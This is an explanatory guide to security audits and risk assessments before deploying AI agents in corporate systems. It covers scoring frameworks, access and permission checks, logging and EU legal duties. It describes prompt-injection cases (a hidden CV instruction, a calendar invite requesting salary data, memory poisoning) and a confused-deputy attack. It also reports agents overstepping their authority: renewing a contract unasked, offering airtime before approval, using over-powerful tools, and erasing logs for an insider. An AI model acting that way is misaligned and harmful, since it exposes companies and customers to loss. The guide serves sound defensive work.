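# Security audits and risk assessments before deploying AI agents in corporate systems: process, budget and return

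## What an AI agent is and why it needs a different security review

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited or no human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent plans, acts, reads the result and adjusts, repeating this until the task is done or it needs human input. Companies now connect agents to email, customer records, code and payment systems. Before granting that access, they need a security review to judge whether it is safe enough. The review takes money and time, so the company also has to decide how much review a given agent is worth.

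### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may respond in a way no programmer specified in advance, by asking whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive and then using what it finds there to continue.

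An AI agent has several parts. The model interprets text and picks the next action. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools, data and execution environment. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as searching a database, sending email or issuing a refund. Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. Memory is whatever the agent stores during one task and reads in a later one.

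People use the word "harness" in two ways, which can cause confusion when talking to a vendor. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails around the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for the whole surrounding layer of software and configuration, which is the more useful sense for a review. A harness alone doesn't isolate anything. If it runs on a laptop with an open network connection, the agent can reach much of what the laptop can reach.

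An agent's memory is easy to overlook. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong fact in memory can carry over into later decisions. The damage may surface long after the task that caused it and may affect a different customer.

### One invoice, handled three ways

An AI agent differs from both an employee and an ordinary program. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, compares how all three handle the same invoice workflow. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and vendor record, notices odd details, and either proceeds or asks someone senior. Conventional software quickly applies fixed validation and payment rules, the same way every time, and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and the emails around it,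 chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

The employee, the program and the agent all produce the same outcome when an invoice is approved. They differ when something unplanned happens. Suppose the company's document-signing subscription, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and escalates. The program stops because no rule covers renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it complete the task, and try to pay.

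Every technical check might pass at that point, since the vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the assigned task and adding an approval step that the agent can't influence. No attacker is involved in this example, but an agent can do damage just by being resourceful, and the company that deployed it remains responsible for the outcome.

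### Four terms a reviewer needs

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its owner's intent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening model to approve it for interview.

In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely, because a database engine treats commands and data differently and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Filters and training make prompt injection harder, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects that developers may never be able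 to eliminate it the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He warns buyers against any product whose maker claims to "stop" it.

A confused deputy is a trusted program, here an agent, that someone tricks into using its rights for a person who lacks them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes one case. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out those actions.

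Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. A calendar bot breaks this rule if it can read everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.

Blast radius is the harm an agent could still do, by mistake or under attack, even when the enforced controls work. For example, if an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve, that person can stop a bad email, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route.

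Nobody can rule out prompt injection, so a large part of reviewing an agent is limiting the damage an injection could do and then checking that those limits work.

### Why a review designed for fixed software falls short

Security teams have reviewed software for decades with methods that rely on three assumptions. These mostly held for earlier software, but AI agents strain all three. The first is that a program given the same input does the same thing, so one good test is enough to check a behavior. The second is that code and data are separate, so a reviewer can read the code and know what will run. The third is that permissions that are harmless individually are roughly harmless in combination.

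An agent that completes a task once may fail when it runs the same task again. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces for a day, with colleagues played by other language models, and ran each of 100 everyday tasks three times. On the tasks with three graded runs, the best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, succeeded at least once on 84.0% but every time on only 50.0%. In one task, it worked as a television programming director and had to deal with an advertiser whose show had lost its slot. It passed every check on one run, but on the other two it offered the advertiser new airtime before the sales manager had agreed. In 16 of the 32 tasks where the agent had mixed results, a failing run included something the task had required it not to do.

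These failure rates are probably higher than ordinary office work would produce, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four trial models had failed. Reviewers should still care about the gap between "once" and "every time". An agent that takes a forbidden action in one run out of three passes a single test two times in three, but passes ten in a row less than 2% of the time, so ten repetitions will usually expose it. If it takes that action in only one run out of a hundred, it passes ten in a row about 90% of the time and then goes on to handle thousands of real emails.

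Consistency is also separate from capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it by taking the success rate *p* over repeated runs of each task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on each task scores 0. Consistent failure is still bad, but a reviewer will find it. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

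That was in February 2026, and models have improved a lot since. Even so, when Barres and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the newer models in *CoworkerBench*, failures to do something required fell by 30%, while cases of doing something forbidden fell by only 10%. Forbidden actions matter most for security, so a company probably shouldn't assume that paying for more reasoning will prevent them.

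Agents also lack the usual separation between code and data. Li and colleagues explain in their paper for the AI company Perplexity that plain text acts as code in an agent, because it steers which tools the model calls, and text that appears during a task can become the next prompt. A reviewer can therefore read every line of the company's source code and still not see an instruction that will steer the agent, because it may come from an email a stranger has yet to write. They add that desktop security developed around human users, who, unlike agents, act fairly slowly and are often deterred by the prospect of consequences.

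Tools that are reasonable to approve separately can create a risk together. A company might approve one tool that reads customer records and another that sends email. Together they form a path for leaking those records, even without an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes this threat, in which individually authorised calls add up to more than any single policy was meant to allow. A reviewer can't test every chain, since ten tools make 45 pairs and, counting order and repeats, 1,000 possible chains of three calls. OpenAI therefore advises security teams to test risky combinations deliberately, as well as each capability alone.

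The older methods are still useful. When NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on agent security, it noted that agents share some risks with other software, such as weak authentication. Li and colleagues cite a one-click attack on a local agent in which the model's behaviour played no part. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among the commenters that agents bring new threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this position, and sellers of agents have their own reasons to prefer rules they already follow.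 But the six government agencies, which have nothing to sell, also want companies to handle agents within their established security frameworks.

### Risk assessment, security test, audit

People use "audit" loosely for at least three different kinds of security check, and a company that orders the wrong one will pay for results that don't answer its question.

| | Who does it | What it examines | What it delivers |
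|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company itself, usually its security team with the agent's business owner | What could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be | A ranked list of risks and the controls each one needs |
| Security test | Skilled people or automated tools, in-house or hired | Whether the agent or its surroundings fail under deliberate attack | The attacks that worked, with evidence and suggested fixes |
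| Audit | An independent auditor | Whether controls meet a stated standard | A report or certificate |

A risk assessment is a judgement made largely on paper. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want it to cover reversibility as well as impact and likelihood. This makes sense because a wrong entry in a ticket is easy to correct, while an email full of personal data can't be taken back once the agent has sent it.

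Security tests include penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teaming, in which they act as an adversary with a goal, such as getting the agent to pay out money. The agencies recommend both, with a specific focus on how agents behave. These tests find real weaknesses, but only those exposed by the attacks the testers try.

An audit has the advantage of being independent and using a fixed standard, but it covers only what that standard requires. If the standard has no requirement about prompt injection, a company can pass the audit with an agent that follows instructions in any email it receives.

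### The running example: a customer support agent

The company and figures in the following example are invented. A software company with 1,000 employees wants an agent for customer support. The agent would read incoming email and support tickets, look up any of 50,000 customer records, send replies, and issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The company expects it to bring in $280,000 a year after running costs, but before the cost of a review or of anything going wrong.

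This proposal is ordinary, but it has the problems described above. Anyone can write to a support address, so anyone can put text in front of this agent. The agent can both read private data and send email, which is the risky combination. The $200 limit applies to each refund, not to the total. If a manipulated agent issues a hundred $200 refunds before anyone notices, the company loses $20,000.

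The cautious advice would rule out much of the design. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Customers may see only their own record and may not grant themselves refunds, so the rule, applied strictly, would remove the refund tool, nearly all of the record access and presumably a fair share of the $280,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also describe a hypothetical company similar to this one, where an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker takes the component over. Because the agent checked permissions only once, at start-up, the attacker can move on to billing and refunds.

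The company in the example might still reasonably go ahead, perhaps with a narrower agent than the one it first had in mind. To find out, it would work through the review in this order:

1. List the company's agents and decide how much review each one needs.
2. Examine what the agent can read, change and send.
3. Check the vendor's certificates and answers.
4. Commission an independent security test.
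5. Read the test results.
6. Add up what the review costs and how long it takes.
7. Weigh that cost against the risk.
8. Decide on release, and on what would trigger another review.

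## Listing the agents and deciding how much review each one needs

A company can only review the agents it knows about, so the work starts with an inventory of every agent it runs or is trying out. The security team then ranks these agents by risk so that it can spend most of its time on the ones that could do the most harm.

### The inventory entry and the intake form

The checklist in OpenAI's guide requires each inventory entry to list an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. It covers pilots as well as finished deployments, which is sensible because a pilot connected to the real customer database can leak the same data.

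The entry should also record who runs the harness, since that determines who can inspect and fix it. If the company runs it, the company controls the credentials, the access rules and the machine the agent works on. If a vendor runs it, the vendor has to secure the service and isolate its customers from one another, but the company still decides who may use the agent, what data it sees and which actions need approval. In a mixed arrangement, a vendor's agent may call a connector inside the company's network, and the company still has to secure that connector.

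For the customer support agent, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Business purpose | Answer routine requests and settle small refunds |
| Data and systems reached | Support inbox, ticket system, all 50,000 customer records, payment system |
| Actions possible | Read any record; send email, to any address unless the email tool prevents it; issue any number of refunds of up to $200 each |
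| Who runs the harness | The vendor; the company sets the agent's access |

The team proposing a new agent should add it to the list by filling in an intake form before anyone grants the agent access. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, recommends a simple form or checklist on which developers declare what the system can do, which risks apply and which controls they have put in place. A central team then checks the answers.

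A useful question for the form, based on OpenAI's idea of a "maximum completed effect", is "What is the most serious thing the agent can finish before somebody else has to make a decision?" For the support agent, the answer is a series of wrong refunds and leaked records that continues until a person notices.

### Agents that nobody announced

An intake form only covers agents that somebody proposes. Others are added to software the company has already approved. OpenAI warns that after an update, a connector that could only read data may be able to change it or send it somewhere new. It advises keeping new actions switched off until the connector's owner has reviewed them. A vendor can also add an agent to a help-desk or sales product that the company has used for years. The contract and the login stay the same, so nobody thinks to fill in a form.

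Employees bring in agents too. Someone who connects a personal AI assistant to a work mailbox gives it access to everything in that mailbox. OpenAI notes that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less governed tools, so a slow review process may lead some employees to use agents that nobody has reviewed.

The security team therefore has to search for agents. It can check which outside applications employees have authorised to use their work accounts, search expense claims for AI subscriptions, look for network traffic to model providers, and read the release notes of its main software suppliers. These checks won't find every agent, and may miss one that runs on a private laptop and works from a copied file. Approving harmless agents quickly probably helps as much as searching, because people are more willing to declare a tool if they expect to keep it.

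### Scoring an agent by what it can do

With the list in hand, the company needs a way to rank it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) offers one of the simplest. The alliance is a non-profit industry body, and its method begins by asking for the worst case if the system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. A reviewer then scores four factors and multiplies them:

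risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

| Factor | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality: how much the company depends on the system | A convenience | Affects customers or staff, but has a workable fallback | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
| Autonomy: how far it can act without approval | Recommends, and a person acts | Takes bounded actions under approvals, rate limits or policy constraints | Chains tools, calls outside services, starts other agents or adapts between sessions |
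| Permission: what it can read, change or run | Narrow, read-only access to data that isn't sensitive | Targeted changes, or sensitive data behind strong internal barriers | Changes production systems or policies, moves data between security zones, or impersonates users |
| Impact: the most harm one bad event could plausibly do | Isolation, rate limits and easy rollback contain it | (no description given) | It spreads widely and is hard to undo |

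In the alliance's two examples, a tool that suggests content to marketers scores 1 on every factor, for a total of 1. An agent that can rotate access policies (the rules on who may use which systems) in production scores 48 in total.

The 48 is a mistake. The four scores printed beside it are 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The paper also says its scale has five points but lists only three, so the 48 may be left over from an earlier version. The same number appears in the alliance's preview of the method, *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025). A company that adopts the method should use the three-point scale and read the example as 54.

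The paper sorts systems into low, medium and high risk but doesn't give the scores that separate the tiers. It describes the tiers by their consequences, which are minor and easily reversed for low risk, harmful but recoverable for medium, and severe or catastrophic for high. Companies that want numeric boundaries have to choose their own. Totals run from 1 to 81, and dividing that range into equal thirds works badly because 70 of the 81 possible combinations would land in the lowest third and only an agent with 3 on every factor would reach the highest.

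Here is how the support agent might score, as first proposed and with two changes:

| Version | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| A person approves each refund | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Approval, and the agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Criticality is 2 because staff could go back to answering the email themselves. Autonomy starts at 3 because the agent chains tools and nothing limits its total spending. Permission is 3 because the agent can read any record and send what it reads outside the company. Impact is 3 because nobody can recall 50,000 leaked records.

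Requiring approval for refunds cuts the total by a third but does nothing to prevent the leak, which is the worst outcome. Restricting the record lookup would help more, and that change alone would bring the total down to 24.

The support agent as proposed also gets the same total as the agent that can rewrite access policies. The alliance's examples put a support chatbot that issues refunds in the medium tier because the company can correct a wrong refund. That is reasonable for refunds, but the support agent scores higher because it can access customer records.

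### Two other ways to rank agents

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers an alternative to multiplying scores. It rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, memory, data sensitivity and the routes by which data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, whatever its other scores, and so does full autonomy. This rule is meant to stop several low scores from cancelling out a dangerous one. For example, the paper's profile of a decision-support system averages only 1.42, but it goes into the high tier because some such systems use regulated data, which gives it a 3 on data sensitivity.

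This rule clearly puts the support agent in the high tier, because the agent deals with the public and can't take back emails it has sent. Requiring approval for refunds would change neither fact, so the agent would stay in that tier.

The drawback is that very few agents rate as low risk. An agent has to score 1 on all twelve dimensions to qualify, and none of the seven typical profiles in the paper does. Four rate as high risk and three as medium, including a tool that only suggests code as a developer types. The ranking doesn't save the security team much work if nearly every agent needs an enhanced review.

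Khoo and colleagues rate each of an agent's risks separately instead of giving the agent one score. A reviewer lists the agent's capabilities, such as making business transactions or sending official communications without human oversight, and looks up the known risks of each in a shared register. The reviewer then rates every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. A risk needs controls if both its impact and likelihood ratings reach the company's chosen thresholds.

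In their example of a research agent that searches the web, 38 risks apply and 10 pass the thresholds, which leads to 17 controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites is one of the 10, with 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. A second example, an agent that builds and deploys simple web apps, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass, partly because the imagined company sets a lower threshold for likelihood. This takes longer than multiplying four numbers, but the team ends up with a list of things to fix. (Both frameworks shorten their names to "ARC", so it's worth checking which one a vendor means.)

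Neither paper tests its method on real deployments. Liu and colleagues call their profiles illustrative, and at least one looks wrong because it gives payment agents the lowest score for authority to act, although their rubric reserves the highest score for full authority to carry out transactions. Khoo and colleagues use two hypothetical agents and leave validation to future work. The Cloud Security Alliance also offers illustrations but no test results. Its later *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) proposes rating AI services, including agents, on evidence from several independent scanners, which would replace some of the judgement in scoring with measurement.

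No one has yet shown that agents with higher scores later cause more harm. Scoring methods are still useful because, with them, reviewers ask the same questions about every agent.

### Where the scores mislead

Multiplying ranks only puts the agents in order. A score of 54 doesn't mean an agent is twice as risky as one that scores 27, because nobody measured the difference between "medium" and "high" before labelling them 2 and 3.

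Even the order of the agents can depend on the numbers assigned to the labels. Suppose one agent scores high on one factor and low on the other three, for a total of 3. Another scores medium on two factors and low on two, for a total of 4. If "high" were worth 5 instead of 3, the first agent would score 5 and rank above the second. The ranking of two agents is only reliable when one scores at least as high as the other on every factor. The support agent with refund approval clearly poses less risk than the one without it, but comparing it with an unrelated coding agent is much less reliable.

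Multiplying the scores also lets low ones offset high ones. An agent with the widest access and the worst possible impact scores only 9 if it's just a convenience and a person carries out its recommendations, while an agent with medium scores throughout gets 16. Yet the first agent could do far more damage by leaking what it reads.

The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells companies to keep the four separate scores alongside the total. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) also calculates how concentrated the risk is. It takes a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1, then multiplies their standard deviation by 200 to get a concentration figure from 0 to 100. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.5 on every item has a concentration of 0. An agent that scores 0 on half the items and 1 on the other half has the same average but a concentration of 100, so the reviewer knows to look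 for a few serious problems. With only four factors, a reviewer can see this from the scores themselves.

Different people will also score the same agent differently, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own rubric. For the support agent as first proposed, a lenient reviewer could treat the $200 limit as a policy constraint and the customer database as well segmented, and so give it 2 for both autonomy and permission. That would lower the total from 54 to 24. A company can have two people score each agent separately and then discuss any factor on which they differ. The discussion is often more useful than the score, since one of them may not have known what the email tool could do.

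A harder problem is that the team filling in the form usually wants to launch, so it has an incentive to describe an agent as "assisting" staff when it acts alone, or to count someone as a human reviewer who approves 400 actions a day without reading them.

Reviewers should score what the agent can do, not what it's meant to do. The alliance advises listing the identities and tokens a system uses and working out what they can access. To assess autonomy, it advises considering every action available to the system, not just whether there is a "human in the loop". In practice, the security team should take the permission score from the account settings and the autonomy score from the list of enabled tools. An approval step should lower the score only if the agent can't get around it. An instruction telling the agent to ask first shouldn't count, because a prompt injection could override it.

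These scores rank whole agents. Individual flaws found in a security test get a severity score of their own.

### When the law requires more than the score does

Some agents need a fuller assessment whatever their score. For companies that handle the data of people in Europe, the most likely reason is Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and it mentions new technologies in particular. It always requires one for some kinds of processing, such as large-scale processing of health data, or automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

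The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people in the records and the measures against those risks. A security team used to thinking about losses to the company may leave these risks out.

The support agent isn't a clear-cut case. Refusing somebody a $200 refund probably doesn't have serious effects. But the agent would use a new technology on 50,000 people's records, and strangers can try to manipulate it. If those customers include people in the EU, the company should do the assessment or write down why it believes it doesn't have to.

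The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so its "high-risk" category can differ from a capability score. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance puts a CV-screening tool in its medium tier, while the Act treats employment decisions as high-risk. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, also lists education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure as high-risk areas.

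The Act's dates changed in July 2026, so older guides give the wrong ones. The duties for those uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now begin on December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices follow on August 2, 2028.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays to technical standards as one reason for the changes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

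Certain organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before deployment, from the same date in December 2027. The European Commission is accepting comments on a draft questionnaire for this assessment until January 15, 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A company planning an agent for hiring or lending could use the draft now, since an agent released in early 2027 may well still be running when the duty begins. Cooley notes that some systems already on the market can avoid the new requirements as long as their design doesn't change significantly, but agents change often and may lose this exemption.

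Customer support isn't among the high-risk uses Cooley lists, but the lawmakers did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot. That duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and plausibly covers an agent that answers customers' emails, so the company should plan to tell its EU customers when an AI is answering them.

### Matching the tier to the depth of review

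Given the problems with the totals, a company could set each agent's tier by its permission and impact scores, because these two factors limit how much harm it can do. An agent that scores 3 on either is high tier. An agent is low tier only if it scores 1 on both and has no 3 on any other factor. All other agents are medium tier. The team then uses the total only to decide which agents within a tier to review first. This rule of thumb is untested, as are the published methods.

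Under this rule, the support agent starts in the high tier and stays there if the company only adds approval for refunds. It drops to medium once the company also restricts the record lookup. The support team therefore has a reason to narrow the agent's access early, since a high-tier review costs more and takes longer.

The alliance similarly matches the number of controls to a system's risk. In one example, a company applies 150 of the more than 240 controls in the alliance's catalogue to a medium-risk system and all of them to a high-risk one. The table below adapts that approach to agents. Agents in any tier also need whatever assessments the law requires.

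| Tier | Example | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent that drafts marketing text for a person to edit | Intake form; quick check that the real access matches the form; basic data and login controls; fast approval |
| Medium | The support agent with refund approval and access only to the record of the customer who wrote | Everything in the low tier, plus a written risk assessment, a full access review, a check of the vendor's evidence, a security test that includes prompt injection, logging and an incident plan |
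| High | The support agent as first proposed, or an agent that can change access policies | Everything in the medium tier, plus a security test by outsiders, an independent audit at least once a year, a tested way to stop the agent, and acceptance of the residual risk by a named senior person |

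## Reviewing what the agent can read, change and send

An agent in the medium or high tier needs a full access review. The security team traces how text from a stranger could lead the agent to do harm, and checks that a control outside the model would prevent that harm. This is a form of threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what would limit the damage.

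### Drawing the paths through the agent

A security engineer starts by drawing the data flow with the agent's owner and whoever configured it. They draw a box for every source the agent reads, every system it can change and every place it can send data, then connect the boxes with arrows, each labeled with the account or token the agent uses there. It's best to copy these labels from the live settings, because the design document may omit access added during a pilot.

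Next, they mark every input that an outsider can influence. For the support agent, incoming email is the obvious one, while attachments and the "company name" field that customers fill in are easier to miss. They also mark the agent's memory and the answers it gets from tools, which OpenAI warns can shape its behaviour as directly as a user's instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the hidden instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites.

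The team then lists every consequential action, meaning anything that moves money, changes records or sends data outside the company. Reading sensitive records belongs on the list too, because the data might leave by a route the team didn't map.

Finally, for each path from a marked input to a listed action, the team looks for an enforced limit. A limit is enforced if it holds even when an attacker fully controls what the model writes. For example, a $200 limit on refunds is enforced if the payment system rejects anything higher, but not if it is only written in the agent's instructions.

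*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a calendar assistant. A person asks the assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the person's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The agent reads the invitation, tries to look up the salary in the HR system, and then tries to send an email. Both attempts fail because the agent has permission only to read that week's calendar for this task. This protection doesn't depend on a filter recognising the line as an attack, so rewording the line wouldn't give the agent access to the HR system.

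Besides hidden instructions, OpenAI's list of failures to test includes stolen credentials, a compromised integration, and an agent that repeats an action until it disrupts a service or runs up a large bill.

### Six checks and the evidence for each

Surapani and colleagues also provide a pre-deployment checklist and want every answer backed by evidence, such as a policy file, a log extract or a test result. For most of the checks below, the best evidence is a test in which the reviewer uses the agent's own credentials to try something the agent shouldn't be able to do, and confirms that the system refuses.

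The agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's, so that the company can see what it did and restrict it without locking out a person. To check this, the reviewer finds the agent's account in the company directory and disables it in a test environment. The agent should stop working and no employee should lose access. But a separate identity can hide which person the agent is acting for, so the log has to link each call to that person. Surapani and colleagues found that in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's platform for running agents, a company can trace every call to the agent's role but not to the person for whom it acts.

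Credentials should be short-lived and cover only the current task. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which each new task gets a token tied to the agent and to the person or system that started it. The agent's software exchanges this for a narrower token that works for one system and one kind of action, and soon expires. For the support agent, this token could open one customer's record for 15 minutes. The reviewer should read the scope and expiry time of a real token, try it on a different record, and try it again after it expires.

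Companies rarely limit people's access this tightly, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. Nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the agent becomes. But if a language model reads the task and sets the permissions, an attacker may be able to gain more access by manipulating the task description. The support agent can avoid this problem because the ticket system already records which customer each ticket belongs to.

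The system that holds the data or the money should check permission on every request. Surapani and colleagues' calendar example suggests that the harness should check too. The harness can detect that the request to send an email came from an invitation, but its check misses any call that bypasses it. The email service can check every message, but it can determine only that the token is valid and the recipient is outside the company, so it has to either block all outside email or let the email requested by the invitation through.

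The reviewer tests the affected system by sending a forbidden request straight to it with the agent's credential. Surapani and colleagues also describe a test for stale permissions. A user allows an agent to query a database for an hour, then withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before that point must succeed and a query at minute 50 must fail. Checking the earlier queries matters because a system that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Detailed checks may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds to each call, which is a problem for some agents but hardly noticeable for one that answers email.

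Outbound limits control where the agent can send data. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a study of protections for coding agents, describes blocking all network traffic by default or allowing only approved domains. Email needs its own limit because an approved mail server can forward a message to anyone. From inside the agent's environment, the reviewer should try to reach an unlisted website and email an unlisted address, then confirm that both attempts fail and appear in the log. The reviewer should also check the approved list for file-sharing sites, where an attacker could open an account to receive the data.

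Isolation limits what the agent's process can reach on the machine and network where it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, so that an attacker who takes over one can't move on to the next. To check the isolation, the reviewer can list the files, saved passwords and neighbouring systems visible from inside the agent's environment. The list should be short, and someone should be able to explain every item on it. If a vendor runs the agent, the company usually can't do this check itself and has to ask the vendor for evidence.

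Logs should connect the person, the agent, the action and its effect. OpenAI's minimum is a record of who started the task, which agent carried it out, which tool it called, where the call went, any approvals or refusals, and what changed. A good test is to pick a refund at random and ask someone outside the project to trace it back to the customer's email and the employee who approved it.

The agent must not be able to edit its own logs. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that is supposed to have that power.

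A list of tool calls may also contain too little detail to explain what went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step agent tasks and planted a fault in half of them, such as an old approval that the agent reused. With a log of tool calls alone, they detected 17% of the violations. With a fuller record, which also tracked where each piece of text came from and which approval covered each action, they detected 98%. They designed both the record and the faults, so the detection rate would probably be lower in a real deployment, but the difference is large enough to justify asking what a vendor's logs leave out.

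While testing the logs, the team should practise stopping the agent and revoking its access as two separate steps. A token may keep working in another service after the task ends, and revoking it may not stop work already under way.

Companies don't yet have a finished US government guide to follow. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible NIST project on the subject in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but NCCoE is still asking for comments through the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Vendors may point instead to the authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Those rules govern whether an agent may connect to a tool server and with what scope, but not whether a particular call fits the task.

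### Tools that are harmless alone

Checking permissions at each system doesn't catch the leak path described earlier, in which one tool reads customer records and another sends email. Both the lookup and the email are permitted, and neither system's check detects that the email contains the customer's record. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that keeps the total information an agent can gather over several calls within what its task requires. The reviewer therefore has to find these combinations of tools in advance.

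The team can mark each tool that reads sensitive data and each one that can send data out, then examine only the pairs that combine the two. This is less work than testing every chain of calls. If three of an agent's ten tools read sensitive data and two others can send it out, the team needs to check only 6 of the 45 possible pairs.

Some tools send data without appearing to. A web search passes the agent's query to an outside company. A comment on a ticket may trigger an automatic email to the customer. Opening a link can leak a record if the agent puts it in the web address. Tools that run code need particular care. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted internet access can bypass higher-level controls.

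Once the team finds a dangerous pair of tools, it can narrow what the agent reads, restrict where it sends, or remove one of them. Splitting the tools between two agents helps only if the agent that reads the data can't pass it to the other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking at the design stage how permissions held by several agents might combine. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) lists tool chaining among the risks that appear only in the assembled system, so a vendor's safety tests of the model alone won't cover it.

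The team should also remove powerful tools that the agent doesn't need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of cases while a narrow one was still available.

Temporary errors made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 cases, but in another 35 it chose one after two narrow tools failed. In tests on three small models, a prompt telling the agent to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once tools began to fail. Newer models may well do better, and the best ones in the study already stayed below 10%, but a company can prevent an agent from choosing a powerful tool by not connecting it.

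### Five categories of risk and the procurement agent

The six agencies' May 2026 guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Its examples are all hypothetical.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's rights to approve payments |
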